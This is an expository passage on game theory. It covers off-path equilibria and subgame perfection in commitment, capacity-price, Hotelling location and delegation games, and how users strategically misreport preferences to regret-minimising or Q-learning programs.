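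Bizzotto and colleagues show that the leader earns at least its lowest Cournot payoff if the menu divides its actions into intervals that do not overlap. The same holds for overlapping intervals if the game has only one Cournot outcome. A leader that can choose not to commit can also secure its lowest Cournot payoff, and one that can commit to any single action can secure the Stackelberg payoff.

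Overlap between the sets hurts the leader in their second example, in which two firms with complementary production processes choose locations between 0 and 1. The three Cournot outcomes are all worth 0.5 to the leader. Suppose the leader must commit either to locations up to 0.6 or to locations from 0.4 upwards. Both sets contain the midpoint, which would give it 0.5. But the lower set also allows an equilibrium in which the leader chooses 0.6 and the follower 0.7, and the upper set allows its mirror image. If the firms play these equilibria, the leader gets 0.475 whichever set it chooses.

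How strongly the firms react to each other also matters. When there is a single Cournot outcome and the usual regularity conditions hold, some menu gives the leader less than its Cournot payoff if the product of the two reaction functions' slopes exceeds one half. That product is about 0.69 in the example with falling costs. It is 0.25 in the duopoly from the delegation example, where the paper's formula implies that no menu could reduce the leader's profit below 25.

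One could also assume that the players reach the leader's favourite equilibrium in every subgame. The leader then earns at least its highest Cournot payoff. Bizzotto and colleagues find forward induction less reliable for this purpose. It removes some bad equilibria but has no effect when the unreached subgame has only one equilibrium.

### Price wars that nobody starts

In Kreps and Scheinkman's model, firms choose capacities and then prices, and some of the price games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. The firms never play these games in the equilibrium Kreps and Scheinkman found, but the result depends on what would happen in them.

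In the same duopoly, suppose the cost of 5 per unit consists of 2 for building a unit of capacity and 3 for using it. Customers go to the cheaper firm first, and the more expensive firm sells to those who are left. Kreps and Scheinkman assumed efficient rationing, which means the cheaper firm serves the customers willing to pay most. Each firm then builds 5, the Cournot output, and both charge 10. Neither gains by charging less, because it already sells everything it can make. A firm that charges p > 10 sells 15 − p and, before paying for capacity, earns (p − 3)(15 − p), which falls as p rises above 9. At a price of 10, each firm earns 25 after paying for capacity.

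Now let firm 1 build 10 units while firm 2 keeps 5. All 15 units sell only at a price of 5, where firm 1 would earn 20 before the cost of its capacity. Firm 1 can earn 36 by charging 9 and selling 6 units to the customers firm 2 cannot serve. Firm 2 can then charge slightly less than 9 and still sell its 5 units. But firm 1 would rather undercut firm 2 and sell all 10 of its units, and firm 2 would undercut in turn, until the price reaches 6.6. At that price, selling 10 units earns firm 1 exactly 36, so it does just as well by returning to 9.

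No pair of prices is stable, so both firms randomise between 6.6 and 9. Firm 1 earns 36 on average, or 16 after paying 20 for its capacity. Any capacity above 6 gives the same 36 before that cost, so firm 1 has no reason to build so much.

Firm 1 would gain from the deviation if the price war were worth more than 45 to it. That value depends on which customers the higher-priced firm keeps. Davidson and Deneckere (1986), in *Long-Run Competition in Capacity, Short-Run Competition in Price, and the Cournot Model*, found that the Cournot outcome is unlikely to emerge. They analysed the alternative of proportional rationing, in which every customer willing to pay the low price has the same chance of getting it. The higher-priced firm therefore keeps some customers with a high willingness to pay.

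Suppose firm 1 has built 10 units and firm 2 charges 7. Customers want 13 units at that price, and firm 2 supplies 5. Under efficient rationing, firm 1's best price above 7 is again 9, which earns 36. Under proportional rationing, 8/13 of the demand remains at every higher price. Firm 1 can then charge 11.5, sell about 5.2 units and earn about 44.5, so being undercut hurts it less.

The change also affects the Cournot capacities. If both firms have built 5 and firm 2 charges 10, half of the demand is left for firm 1 at any higher price. Firm 1 earns about 36.1 by charging 11.5, compared with 35 by charging 10. So (10, 10) is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms randomise even when neither has built more than the Cournot output. In that price game an extra unit of capacity adds about 2.6 to a firm's average earnings and costs 2, so each firm wants to build more than 5. Ristić and Njegovan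 explain more generally in *Demand Rationing Rules* that a firm that expects its rival to charge more than the Cournot price benefits from spare capacity, because it can undercut the rival and sell more.

Davidson and Deneckere conclude that the equilibrium tends to be more competitive than Cournot's model predicts, with firms of unequal size. But Ristić and Njegovan also report an experiment by Jacobs and Requate (2016) in which proportional rationing led to higher prices and profits.

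Neither rule is obviously right. Efficient rationing fits a market where buyers can resell freely, or where the customers willing to pay the most live nearest to the shop and hear of the low price first. Proportional rationing fits a queue in which people arrive in random order. Customers who find it hard to switch firms would produce another pattern.

The Cournot result can also hold under proportional rationing, and *Consumer Rationing and the Cournot Outcome* (Lepore, 2011) gives a sufficient condition for this. In the duopoly here, the result holds if the whole cost of 5 goes into building capacity and production is free. A price of 10 then brings in the most revenue from any fixed share of the demand, so a firm whose rival charges 10 has no reason to charge more.

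Moreno and Ubeda's *Capacity precommitment and price competition yield the Cournot outcome* (2006) avoids rationing rules by changing the second stage. Each firm names the lowest price at which it will supply its capacity, and all sales take place at a single market-clearing price, as in the Spanish electricity market. This price game has a pure-strategy equilibrium for every choice of capacities, and for some choices it has several. Yet every pure-strategy equilibrium of the whole game yields the Cournot outcome.

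Their argument shows when which equilibrium is selected off the path does not affect the outcome. In a pure equilibrium, at most one firm can have idle capacity. If that firm had built only what it sells, its rivals could not have responded by selling more, whichever equilibrium followed, because they were already selling everything they could make. The firm's revenue would be no lower, and it would have saved the cost of the idle capacity. So no firm has idle capacity in equilibrium, and each firm's capacity must be the best reply to the others'.

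Moreno and Ubeda also repeat the common objection that a firm choosing its price at random will sometimes regret that price after seeing its rival's, and that prices are easy to change.

### Shops that stand too close together

In Harold Hotelling's 1929 model, two shops choose locations along a street and then set prices. He concluded that the shops would crowd together in the middle. *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) showed that the price stage has no equilibrium for many of the locations his argument relies on.

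Two shops stand on a street one kilometre long, with 100 customers spread evenly along it. Each customer buys one unit from whichever shop is cheaper after adding a walking cost of 1 per kilometre. The goods cost the shops nothing. If the shops are at different points, equally far from opposite ends of the street, the only candidate for an equilibrium is for both to charge 1 and earn 50.

A shop can also take the whole market by charging a little less than 1 − d, where d is the distance between the shops in kilometres. Customers who live beyond the rival all have the same extra distance to walk, so they all switch at the same price. The undercutting shop sells 100 units and earns almost 100(1 − d), which is more than 50 if d is less than 0.5. If each shop is 300 metres from its end, for example, d is 0.4 and undercutting earns almost 60. An equilibrium therefore exists only if each shop is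 within 250 metres of its end, or if both stand on the same spot and charge nothing.

No other pair of prices is an equilibrium either. A shop that sells nothing would lower its price. If both shops sell, then in equilibrium neither can gain from a small change in its own price, which is true only when both prices are 1.

Hotelling was right that a shop gains by moving towards its rival while the price equilibrium exists. If each shop is 200 metres from its own end, one gains about 0.33 by moving ten metres towards the other. Such moves eventually bring the shops so close that no price equilibrium exists, and backward induction then gives no payoffs for their locations. Subgame perfection requires an equilibrium at every pair of locations, so without randomised prices the whole game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if the shops would never choose to stand that close. D'Aspremont and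 colleagues add that the game in which shops choose price and location simultaneously has no Nash equilibrium either.

They repair this by making the cost of walking grow with the square of the distance. For customers beyond the rival's shop, the extra cost of the longer walk then depends on where they are, so they switch gradually as prices change. Every pair of locations now has exactly one price equilibrium, but the conclusion about locations reverses, and each shop does best to stay as far from the other as possible. With the shops at the two ends, both charge 1 and earn 50. If one moves 100 metres inwards and the prices stay at 1, it gets 55 customers and earns 55. In the new equilibrium, though, its price is 0.93 and its rival's is 0.87, and it earns about 48.

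This is the same mistake as holding a rival manager's output fixed after a change of bonus, because the shop that moved inwards would gain only if its rival kept the old price. The repair is also specific to this cost function. D'Aspremont and colleagues mention another example they constructed, in which the cost of walking rises more than proportionally with distance and there is still no price equilibrium.

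One can instead keep Hotelling's costs and let the shops randomise their prices. A theorem that Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin proved in 1986 implies that each price game then has an equilibrium. In 1987 Osborne and Carolyn Pitchik worked out, largely by computation, where the shops would locate. In their solution the shops stand about 270 metres from the ends, just inside the region where no pure equilibrium exists. They usually charge a high price and occasionally a lower one, as in a sale.

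### Continuous choices and a public signal

Randomising guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game, but not in every game where players choose from a continuous range. Robson, Harris and Reny (1995) showed this in *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Continuous Games with Almost Perfect Information* with a simple game that has two stages and simultaneous moves in each. Everyone sees the earlier choices, and payoffs vary continuously with the actions, yet the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

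Failures of this kind come from using small differences as signals. Suppose a player picks a number between −1 and 1, and two others see it and then each choose Left or Right. Both want Left if the number is negative and Right if it is positive, and are indifferent at zero. If the first player picks −0.01 or 0.01 at random, the other two choose the same side, and nobody can predict which. The same is true with −0.001 and 0.001. In the limit the number is always zero, so they can't use it to coordinate, and if they randomise separately with equal odds, they disagree half the time.

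A first player who benefits when the others act together unpredictably, but prefers a smaller number, can improve on every choice except zero, and zero may not work. Rounding the numbers to two decimals would restore an equilibrium, but the last decimal would then serve as a coordination device.

A public random signal has the same effect without the small number. If everyone sees a coin toss before the second stage, the two players can both go Left after heads and Right after tails. Robson and colleagues prove that adding such signals guarantees a subgame-perfect equilibrium in a large class of games, and argue that this is the smallest change that robustly guarantees one.

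Some continuous games need no such signal. Christopher Harris showed in 1985 that continuous games with perfect information and no chance moves always have a subgame-perfect equilibrium, as Luttmer and Mariotti (2003) recall in *The Existence of Subgame‐Perfect Equilibrium in Continuous Games with Almost Perfect Information*. They also give an example with chance moves in which no subgame-perfect equilibrium exists, even though the players move one at a time. Two-stage games with parameter choice usually have simultaneous moves in both stages, so Harris's result does not cover them. The delegation game needs no signal either, because every pair of bonuses leads to a single equilibrium that varies smoothly with the bonuses.

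Greinecker and colleagues trace this and related failures to information that jumps when actions change only slightly. Their simplest example lacks even a Nash equilibrium. Ann picks a number from 0 to 1 and pays that amount, while Bob picks 0 or 1. Ann sees the product of the two numbers and then guesses Bob's, losing 1 to him if she is wrong. Any positive number reveals Bob's choice, so Ann would always do better with a smaller one, but 0 reveals nothing. A public coin would not help her here. If what she sees is noisy enough that its probabilities change only gradually with the actions, the jump disappears and an equilibrium exists.

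A public signal can also add equilibrium outcomes to games that already have equilibria. In the game with X and Y, the players could toss a coin after Y and choose A after heads and B after tails. Player 1 would then get 3 on average from Y, the same as from X, and a slightly biased coin would make player 1 prefer one or the other, depending on the direction of the bias.

Barelli and Duggan, in *Subgame-perfect equilibrium in games with almost perfect information*, show that the public signal adds no new equilibrium payoffs when the game has its own chance moves and no single result of those moves has positive probability. The players can then use the chance moves in place of the signal, so an equilibrium exists without it.

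## How many unreached branches have to be filled in

Random prices and public signals provide an equilibrium in second stages that would otherwise lack one. Subgame perfection requires an equilibrium in every second stage, even those that play could reach only if several players deviated at once. The delegation game shows how much of the off-path plan an equilibrium depends on.

Suppose bonuses must be whole numbers from 0 to 7. Each owner then has eight choices, which makes 64 second-stage games. A bonus of 3 is still the best reply to a bonus of 3, so both owners choose it. One of the 64 games is on the equilibrium path. Another 14 follow a deviation by one owner, seven for each owner, and the remaining 49 follow only if both owners deviate.

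### What the owners compare

The Nash condition lets only one player change strategy at a time. If owner 1 changes, owner 2 still sets 3, so the pair of bonuses is (θ₁, 3). If owner 2 changes, it is (3, θ₂), and if a manager changes, it is still (3, 3). At least one bonus is therefore always 3, so the comparisons use the planned outputs in only 15 second-stage games. Changing the plans for the other 49 does not affect any comparison.

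Suppose both managers plan to produce 10 whenever neither bonus is 3. The price would then be zero, and each owner would lose 50. A manager with a bonus of θ whose rival produces 10 does best by producing (5 + θ)/2, which is never more than 6, so producing 10 each is not an equilibrium in any of these 49 games. The strategies still form a Nash equilibrium with bonuses of 3, outputs of 6 and profits of 18, but they are no longer subgame perfect.

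The 14 games after a single deviation do matter, because owner 1 would drop the bonus if manager 2 did not respond. The Nash condition rules that out, but it would accept a threat to flood the market in those games. An intermediate requirement is to insist on equilibrium play in the 15 games that enter the comparisons and ignore the rest:

| Second-stage games | Number | Nash equilibrium | Intermediate requirement | Subgame perfection |
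|---|---|---|---|---|
| No owner has deviated | 1 | Equilibrium play | Equilibrium play | Equilibrium play |
| One owner has deviated | 14 | Any play that keeps the deviation from paying | Equilibrium play | Equilibrium play |
| Both owners have deviated | 49 | Any play | Any play | Equilibrium play |

The share of second-stage games left unused grows with the number of owners. With three owners, the comparisons use 22 of 512 games. The unused share shrinks if the owners randomise. If each of two owners chose at random between two bonuses, four pairs of bonuses would be on the path and 24 more could be reached by one owner's deviation, leaving 36 unused.

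### Counting deviations

*The Strength of a Little Perfection* (Kalai and Neme, 1992) extends the intermediate requirement to any number of deviations, k. A set of strategies is k-subgame-perfect if it forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame that play can reach with at most k deviations. Simultaneous deviations by two players count as two. In the delegation game, k = 0 is the Nash condition, k = 1 requires equilibrium play in 15 second-stage games, and k = 2 requires it in all 64.

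Kalai and Neme designed the scale for games that the same players repeat many times, where even k = 1 excludes a good deal, including tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 3 if both cooperate, and a player who defects alone gets 5 while the other gets 0. After one defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting and average 2.5 a round each. If the player whose turn it is to retaliate cooperated instead, both would return to 3 a round. A patient player would therefore abandon tit-for-tat after a single deviation.

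Kalai and Neme also revisited Dilip Abreu and Ariel Rubinstein's finding that even a slight preference for simpler strategies sharply reduces the set of equilibrium outcomes in repeated games. Players with this preference are tempted to drop punishments that are never used. The reduction disappears when any level of perfection above the Nash condition is required.

### Candidates who may wait

Osborne's *Candidate Positioning and Entry in a Political Competition* (1993) requires players' plans to cover only the situations that arise when at most one player deviates in each period, however many deviations there are in total. In each of these situations, no player may gain by changing strategy alone. When all players set a parameter once and simultaneously, this again picks out the 15 games.

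Osborne applies the definition to an election with three potential candidates. Voters have favourite positions along a line and vote for the nearest candidate. In each period, a potential candidate who has not yet entered can take a permanent position or wait. Candidates would rather win than tie, rather tie with one rival than stay out, and rather stay out than lose.

In one equilibrium, candidate 1 immediately takes the median voter's position and the others never enter. Suppose the voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and candidate 1 stands at 50. If candidate 2 entered at 60, candidate 3 would enter at 49 and win with 49.5% of the vote to candidate 2's 45%. Candidate 2 therefore stays out.

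In a different proposal, candidates 1 and 2 both enter in the first period and candidate 3 always waits. Candidate 1's full strategy must specify a second-period action, in case it has waited, for every combination of first-period actions by the other two. Only the case in which candidates 2 and 3 both followed the proposal matters, because any other would require a second deviation in the same period.

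Some unreached subgames may have no equilibrium in pure strategies. Osborne proves that if three potential candidates must decide simultaneously whether and where to stand, no pure-strategy equilibrium exists for any distribution of voters. Briata (2010), in *Unilateral Commitments*, describes a version of the election with a fixed last period. If all three candidates are still waiting when that period arrives, they face this simultaneous choice, so this version has no subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies.

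Under the weaker definition, whether the gap matters depends on the proposal. If candidates 1 and 2 plan to enter at once, play reaches the gap only if both hold back in the same period, so the gap can be ignored. (The proposal fails anyway, because either candidate 3 can enter and win, or one of the other two would have done better closer to the median.) If only candidate 1 ever plans to enter, candidate 1 alone could bring play to the last period by waiting every time, so the gap counts.

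For four or five potential candidates, Osborne finds an equilibrium in which all but two enter at the median. The proof specifies what happens after one of the planned entrants goes elsewhere, but it does not need to establish whether an equilibrium exists after two of them do.

### Virtual equilibria and essential collections

Games in which players first restrict their own choices have especially large trees. If two players have eight strategies each and can publicly commit to any non-empty set of them, each has 255 possible commitments. That makes 65,025 second-stage games. Testing any one proposal uses 509 of them, and many of the others follow commitments that no sensible player would make.

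Ignacio García-Jurado and Julio González-Díaz introduced virtual subgame-perfect equilibrium in 2006 for repeated games with such commitments. Briata gives a procedure for finding the relevant subgames. It starts with the whole game, adds every subgame that one player's deviation from the plan can reach, and repeats this from each added subgame until no new ones appear. A virtual subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in each of these subgames, while the other subgames need not have an equilibrium.

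One of Briata's examples is a small two-stage game. Two players simultaneously choose Left or Right, and the game ends unless both choose Right:

| | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Left** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Player 1: Right** | 0, 1 | Matching pennies |

In matching pennies, each player picks a side of a coin. One player wins 1 from the other if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. Whatever they pick, one of them wants to switch, so the second stage has no pure-strategy equilibrium and the whole game has no pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibrium. But a player who deviates alone from (Left, Left) loses 1, and matching pennies starts only if both players deviate. (Left, Left) is therefore the outcome of a virtual subgame-perfect equilibrium.

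The same idea gives a general way to identify which parts of a game tree an equilibrium concept uses. Briata's chapter on this rewrites a joint paper, published in a journal as *Essential collections for equilibrium concepts* by González-Díaz, Briata and colleagues. Fix a game tree without payoffs, a strategy profile and an equilibrium concept. A collection of information sets, counting the ends of the game as information sets, is sufficient if it contains the equilibrium path and passes the following test. Take any payoffs for which the strategies are an equilibrium, and replace those outside the collection with the payoffs of any other game on the same tree that has an equilibrium. The new game must have an equilibrium that agrees with the original strategies everywhere in the collection. The essential collection is the smallest sufficient one that also contains every information set leading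 to its members.

For Nash equilibrium, the essential collection is everything one player's deviation can reach, together with whatever leads there. For subgame perfection, Briata's step-by-step procedure finds the essential collection. In the delegation game, both collections contain the same 15 second-stage games. Subgame perfection also depends on what each manager would earn by deviating from the plan in the 14 games off the path, while the Nash condition does not. For Selten's trembling-hand perfection, the essential collection is the whole tree.

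So a stricter concept uses more of the tree, except among concepts that involve beliefs, where looser ones use more. They allow more beliefs about where a player might be, and each extra belief can make another branch relevant. Sequential equilibrium therefore never uses more of the tree than weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which applies Bayes' rule only on the path of play and leaves other beliefs free.

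An analyst can use an essential collection to test an outcome of a game when some of its rules are unknown. Suppose a regulator might close the market if both bonuses are above 5, and nobody knows what would follow. All the affected pairs are among the 49, so bonuses of 3 remain an equilibrium outcome as long as the completed game has an equilibrium.

### When the weaker and the full requirement agree

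In a two-stage game with simultaneous parameter choice, strategies that meet the intermediate requirement can be made subgame perfect if every second-stage game the requirement doesn't cover has an equilibrium. Having the players play an equilibrium in each of those games leaves the outcome unchanged, because no player's comparisons involved them. Conversely, every subgame-perfect equilibrium meets the intermediate requirement. The two requirements therefore allow the same outcomes exactly when both can be met. If even one of the uncovered games has no equilibrium, only the intermediate requirement can be met.

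Briata proves the general version, in which a game with at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium has the same subgame-perfect and virtual subgame-perfect outcomes.

The weaker requirement does not help when a single deviation can lead to a second stage with no equilibrium. In Hotelling's model with pure prices, from any pair of locations, either shop can move to within a few metres of the other, where no price equilibrium exists. The game therefore has no virtual subgame-perfect equilibrium either.

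Another option is to keep every subgame but tolerate small errors. A subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium requires that no player can gain more than ε by deviating in any subgame. Flesch and Predtetchinski (2015), in *On refinements of subgame perfect ε-equilibrium*, give the example of a player who names a whole number n and receives 1 − 1/n. No choice is optimal because a larger number is always better, but any number above 1/ε gives a payoff within ε of 1. Tolerating small errors works for this game wherever it appears in the tree, but not for matching pennies in pure strategies, where the loser always gains 2 by switching.

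### The case for filling in everything

The 49 games can be ignored only when testing (3, 3). Testing bonuses of 4 and 4 requires a different set of 15 games, and each of the 64 games matters for some proposal. An analyst using backward induction therefore has to solve all 64 before finding the answer. Simplifying the games that don't matter for one proposal can also create false equilibria at others. If an analyst replaced each of the 49 games with a payoff of 1,000 to everyone, (3, 3) would still pass the test, but so would (5, 5).

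A small change in the rules can make us need the outputs in games we skipped. Suppose a new law caps owner 2's bonus at 2. Owner 2 then sets 2 and owner 1 still sets 3. To confirm that 3 is owner 1's best choice, we need the outputs after every pair (θ₁, 2), and all but one of these pairs were among the 49 we skipped.

Several players can also make mistakes at once. If each of two owners independently sets the wrong bonus 5% of the time, both do so in one play out of 400. With 20 players who err independently at the same rate, at least two err in about 26% of plays, so a plan that ignores simultaneous mistakes would be wrong about that often.

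*Viable Nash Equilibria* (Kalai, 2018) lists further reasons to expect several deviations: some players may be irrational, outsiders may bribe or threaten other players, and groups may profit from defecting together. Kalai measures an equilibrium's tolerance by a defection index, the smallest number of defectors that can make some player's equilibrium strategy stop being a best reply, or the number of players if no such number exists.

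In one of Kalai's games, three Democrats and five Republicans each choose E or F and earn 1 for every member of the other party who chooses differently. In one equilibrium, the Democrats choose F and the Republicans choose E. If one Democrat switches to E, a Republican still earns 2 from E and only 1 from F. If two switch, a Republican earns 1 from E and 2 from F, so the index is 2. Kalai connects the index to the earlier scale by letting players announce their choices and then revise them. Announcing the equilibrium and never revising is k-subgame-perfect exactly when k is below the index, so here the plan holds after one deviation but not after two.

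Players may also deviate by agreement. An agreement to drop both bonuses would raise each owner's profit from 18 to 25. Under a plan to produce 10 after every joint deviation, the same agreement would appear to give each owner a loss of 50. Subgame perfection does not test agreements, but a credible entry for (0, 0) is needed to tell whether the owners would gain from this one.

In the delegation game, specifying play after all 64 pairs takes no extra work, because one formula covers them all. The argument for the weaker requirement is strongest where the extra games are hard to solve or have no solution, as in Osborne's election.

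### When one owner chooses first

The count changes if owner 2 sees owner 1's bonus before choosing. Owner 2's strategy then specifies a reply to each of the eight bonuses owner 1 could set. By backward induction, owner 1 sets 5 or 6, depending on how owner 2 breaks a tie after 5, and owner 2 replies with 2.

Suppose owner 1's strategy is to set a bonus of 5, but owner 1 sets 2 instead. Owner 2's strategy is to respond to 2 with 3. Both bonuses now differ from those on the path, but only owner 1 has deviated, because owner 2 has followed their own strategy.

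Checking that 3 is owner 2's best reply to a bonus of 2 from owner 1 means comparing it with the seven other replies, which requires all eight second-stage games that follow that bonus. The same holds for each of owner 1's other bonuses, so all 64 games are needed. Osborne's definition and virtual subgame perfection both require equilibrium play in all of them, because the owners move in different periods and one deviation in each period is enough to reach any pair of bonuses. Briata shows more generally that in games with perfect information, the essential collection for subgame perfection contains every point of the tree.

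Limiting the total number of deviations to one changes the answer. Suppose owner 1 sets a bonus of 3, and owner 2 replies to 3 with 3 and to anything else with 7. The managers follow the formula if owner 1 sets 3 or owner 2 replies with 7. After any other pair of bonuses, they both produce 10, which costs each owner 50. If owner 1 sets 6, owner 2 earns about 5.1 by replying with 7 and loses 50 with any other reply, so the threat to reply with 7 looks optimal. Owner 1 stays at 3 because it earns 18 there and would earn at most 8 by deviating.

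These strategies are 1-subgame-perfect, because the managers choose absurd outputs only after both owners have deviated. If the managers followed the formula everywhere, owner 2 would earn about 10.1 by replying to 6 with 2, so it would drop the threat. Owner 1 would then earn at least 19.4.

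## When the first stage sets up a learning program

In the delegation game, one formula gives the outputs after every pair of bonuses, because each manager chooses the best output. The owners could instead leave the decision to programs that set output every day and adjust it by a fixed learning rule. The parameter is then whatever an owner enters into the program, such as its objective or learning speed. An analyst finds the result of a pair of settings by running the programs and adding up the profits.

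When the first stage sets up a learning program, only the first-stage condition of subgame perfection remains. No owner may gain by unilaterally changing a setting, so the analyst still needs a payoff for settings that nobody chooses. The second-stage condition no longer applies because the programs carry out rules and are not players. A run does not have to end in an equilibrium of the second stage, and its result does not have to be optimal for anyone. The owners are therefore playing a one-shot game, often called a meta-game, in which subgame perfection requires no more than Nash equilibrium.

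As with a manager's contract, a program makes a threat credible only if its owner cannot cancel it later.

A learning program run for a fixed number of rounds always produces a result, even if the second stage has several equilibria or none. However, the result can depend on the learning rule, the number of rounds and chance.

### Users who misreport to their own programs

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study people who rely on such programs, for example advertisers whose software bids for them in a long series of auctions. Their user game works as follows:

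1. Each user i has a true type sᵢ, such as a production cost, and declares a type pᵢ to their own program. The two can differ.
2. The programs play the same game for T rounds. Before each round, a program has its own user's declaration and a record of everyone's past actions, but not the other users' declarations.
3. Each program pursues the payoff that its user's declaration implies.
4. User i receives the average over all rounds of the payoff that the true type implies.

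The programs minimise regret. A program's regret is the difference between what the best single action would have earned over all past rounds and what the program did earn:

Rᵢ = maxₐ Σₜ [uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(aᵢᵗ, a₋ᵢᵗ)].

Here aᵢᵗ is the program's action in round t, and a₋ᵢᵗ is the list of its rivals' actions in that round. A program minimises regret if its regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. Regret is calculated with the rivals' past actions held fixed, so it ignores how they would have reacted to a different action.

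When all programs minimise regret, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions over combinations of actions in which nobody would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. If a game has only one such equilibrium, average play converges to it whichever regret-minimising programs the players use. When two firms compete in outputs with linear demand and constant unit costs, average play converges to the Nash equilibrium of the game with the declared costs.

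In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂ and each unit costs 1/2. If both firms declare their true costs, each produces 1/6 and earns 1/36. If firm 1 instead declares a cost of 3/8, its program produces 1/4, firm 2's program produces only 1/8, and firm 1 earns 1/32. Firm 2 has the same incentive to understate its cost. In equilibrium both declare 2/5, and each produces 1/5 and earns only 1/50.

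This is the delegation game with outputs divided by 30 and profits by 900. Understating the cost has the same effect on a program as a sales bonus has on a manager. The equilibrium declaration is 1/10 too low, which corresponds to the bonus of 3 in the delegation game.

Misreporting costs can also drive a rival out of the market. Suppose the price is 20 − q₁ − q₂ again, and the unit costs are 5 for firm 1 and 11 for firm 2. If both firms declare their true costs, they produce 7 and 1, and firm 1 earns 49. In equilibrium firm 1 declares a cost of 2, which is just low enough that firm 2's program produces nothing. Firm 1 then produces 9, sells at 11 and earns 54.

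### Reacting to a setting through play

With hidden bonuses and a single round, manager 2's output cannot depend on owner 1's bonus, so both owners pay nothing. The declarations in the user game are just as hidden, yet they have the same effect as visible bonuses:

| Duopoly with a price of 20 − q₁ − q₂ and a cost of 5 | Equilibrium parameter | Profit of each owner |
|---|---|---|
| Managers see both bonuses, one round | Bonus of 3 | 18 |
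| Managers see only their own bonus, one round | No bonus | 25 |
| Programs receive only their own owner's declaration, many rounds | Declared cost of 2 | 18 |

Firm 2 never learns what firm 1 declared, but its program does not need this information because it has the record of firm 1's outputs. When firm 1's program produces more, firm 2 earns more by producing less, so its program lowers its output. Testing the declarations with firm 2's output held fixed would therefore give the wrong answer.

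The number of rounds matters because the rival's program needs time to adjust. Suppose firm 2 declares its true cost and firm 1 declares 1.25 instead of 5, which is its best declaration in the long run. For simplicity, assume firm 2's program keeps producing 5 for a while and then switches at once to its new long-run output of 3.75. Firm 1 earns about 21.5 per round before the switch and 28.125 after it, compared with 25 for a true declaration. Misreporting is therefore more profitable only if the adjustment takes less than about 47% of the rounds. If firm 2's program never has time to adjust, the calculation is the same as for hidden bonuses.

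The influence can be harder to trace than in the duopoly. Kolumbus and Nisan give a variant of matching pennies:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

If both users declare their true payoffs, the programs on average play Top two thirds of the time and Left two fifths of the time, and the row user gets 1/5. If the row user instead declares that Top against Left is worth 1 instead of 2, the row program still plays Top two thirds of the time, but the column program plays Left half the time, and the row user's true payoff rises to 1/3.

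The false declaration makes the row program slower to exploit Left. With the true payoff, Top is the better reply once the column program plays Left more than two fifths of the time, but with the declared payoff, Left must be played more than half the time. A move towards Top then drives the column program away from Left. The row program's average behaviour does not change, so an observer who looked only at that average could not detect the false declaration.

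### When honesty is an equilibrium

Kolumbus and Nisan call a user game manipulation-free if true declarations form a Nash equilibrium. In the linear duopoly, this happens only if at least one firm produces nothing under true declarations or both firms have zero costs. Firms with zero costs would prefer to declare negative costs, but the model does not allow this.

In games like the variant of matching pennies, where the players' interests are opposed and the only equilibrium is mixed, honesty is an equilibrium exactly when swapping the players leaves the Nash equilibrium unchanged. Ordinary matching pennies meets this condition. When the condition fails, users misreport, but in equilibrium they get the same payoffs as they would from honest declarations. In the variant, the row user declares 3 instead of 2, the column user declares 1/3 instead of 3, and their payoffs remain 1/5 and 1/3.

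A user with a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do, can still gain by misreporting payoffs. In Bagwell's game C is dominant for the leader, but in a user game the leader can declare payoffs that make S dominant. The leader's program then plays S, the follower's program learns to reply with S, and the leader gets 5 instead of 4. Bagwell's follower would dismiss S as an error because of a prior expectation, but the follower's program has no such expectation and adjusts to what the leader's program keeps doing.

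All these results are for games with a single coarse correlated equilibrium. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in every finite game with more than one, even the average play of some regret-minimising programs never converges, and instead swings between two equilibria more and more slowly. The long-run payoff after such a pair of settings is then undefined, so an analyst has to specify the programs and the number of rounds.

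### Learning rates among commuters

Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, describe their model as a two-stage game. Designers simultaneously pick the settings of their programs, and the programs then choose routes through a road network again and again. Each route's travel cost depends on the shares of travellers who use the different routes:

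| Route | Travel cost |
|---|---|
| Up | 1 + share on Up + share on Cross |
| Down | 1 + share on Down + share on Cross |
| Cross | share on Up + share on Down + 2 × share on Cross |

If everyone takes Cross, each traveller's cost is 2 and nobody gains by switching, so this is the equilibrium of a single round. If half take Up and half take Down, the cost is only 1.5, but this is not an equilibrium because a traveller who switched to Cross would have a cost of about 1.

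The programs are Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of the cost of each route. They take the route with the lowest estimate, except in 1% of rounds, when they pick a route at random. After each trip, a program moves its estimate for the route it took a fraction α, the learning rate, of the way towards the cost of that trip. With α = 1 the estimate is the cost of the last trip on that route, and with α = 0.01 it averages over roughly the last hundred.

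Carissimo and colleagues ran 100 of these programs for 100,000 rounds and repeated each combination of settings 40 times. When all the programs shared a learning rate, rates of about 0.6 to 0.8 gave the lowest travel costs. Traffic repeatedly jumped towards the optimum and drifted back to the equilibrium, because each program updates only its estimate for the route it has just used and its other estimates go out of date.

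To test whether designers would choose the shared rate, the researchers gave 99 programs one rate, varied the rate of the last program, and compared its travel cost with the average. When the others used 0.6, the best rate for the last program was about 0.01, because a slow learner averages out the noise that fast learners create. When the others used rates below 0.05, a high rate such as 0.5 did better, because it follows the slower changes in traffic more closely. At every shared rate they tried, a designer gained by choosing a different rate, so the game has no pure equilibrium in which all designers choose the same rate. They found the same pattern for the rate of random exploration.

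The Nash condition compares a deviator's cost with the cost it would have had at the shared rate, but the test compares it with the population's average cost in the same run. With 100 programs, these two baselines should be nearly equal.

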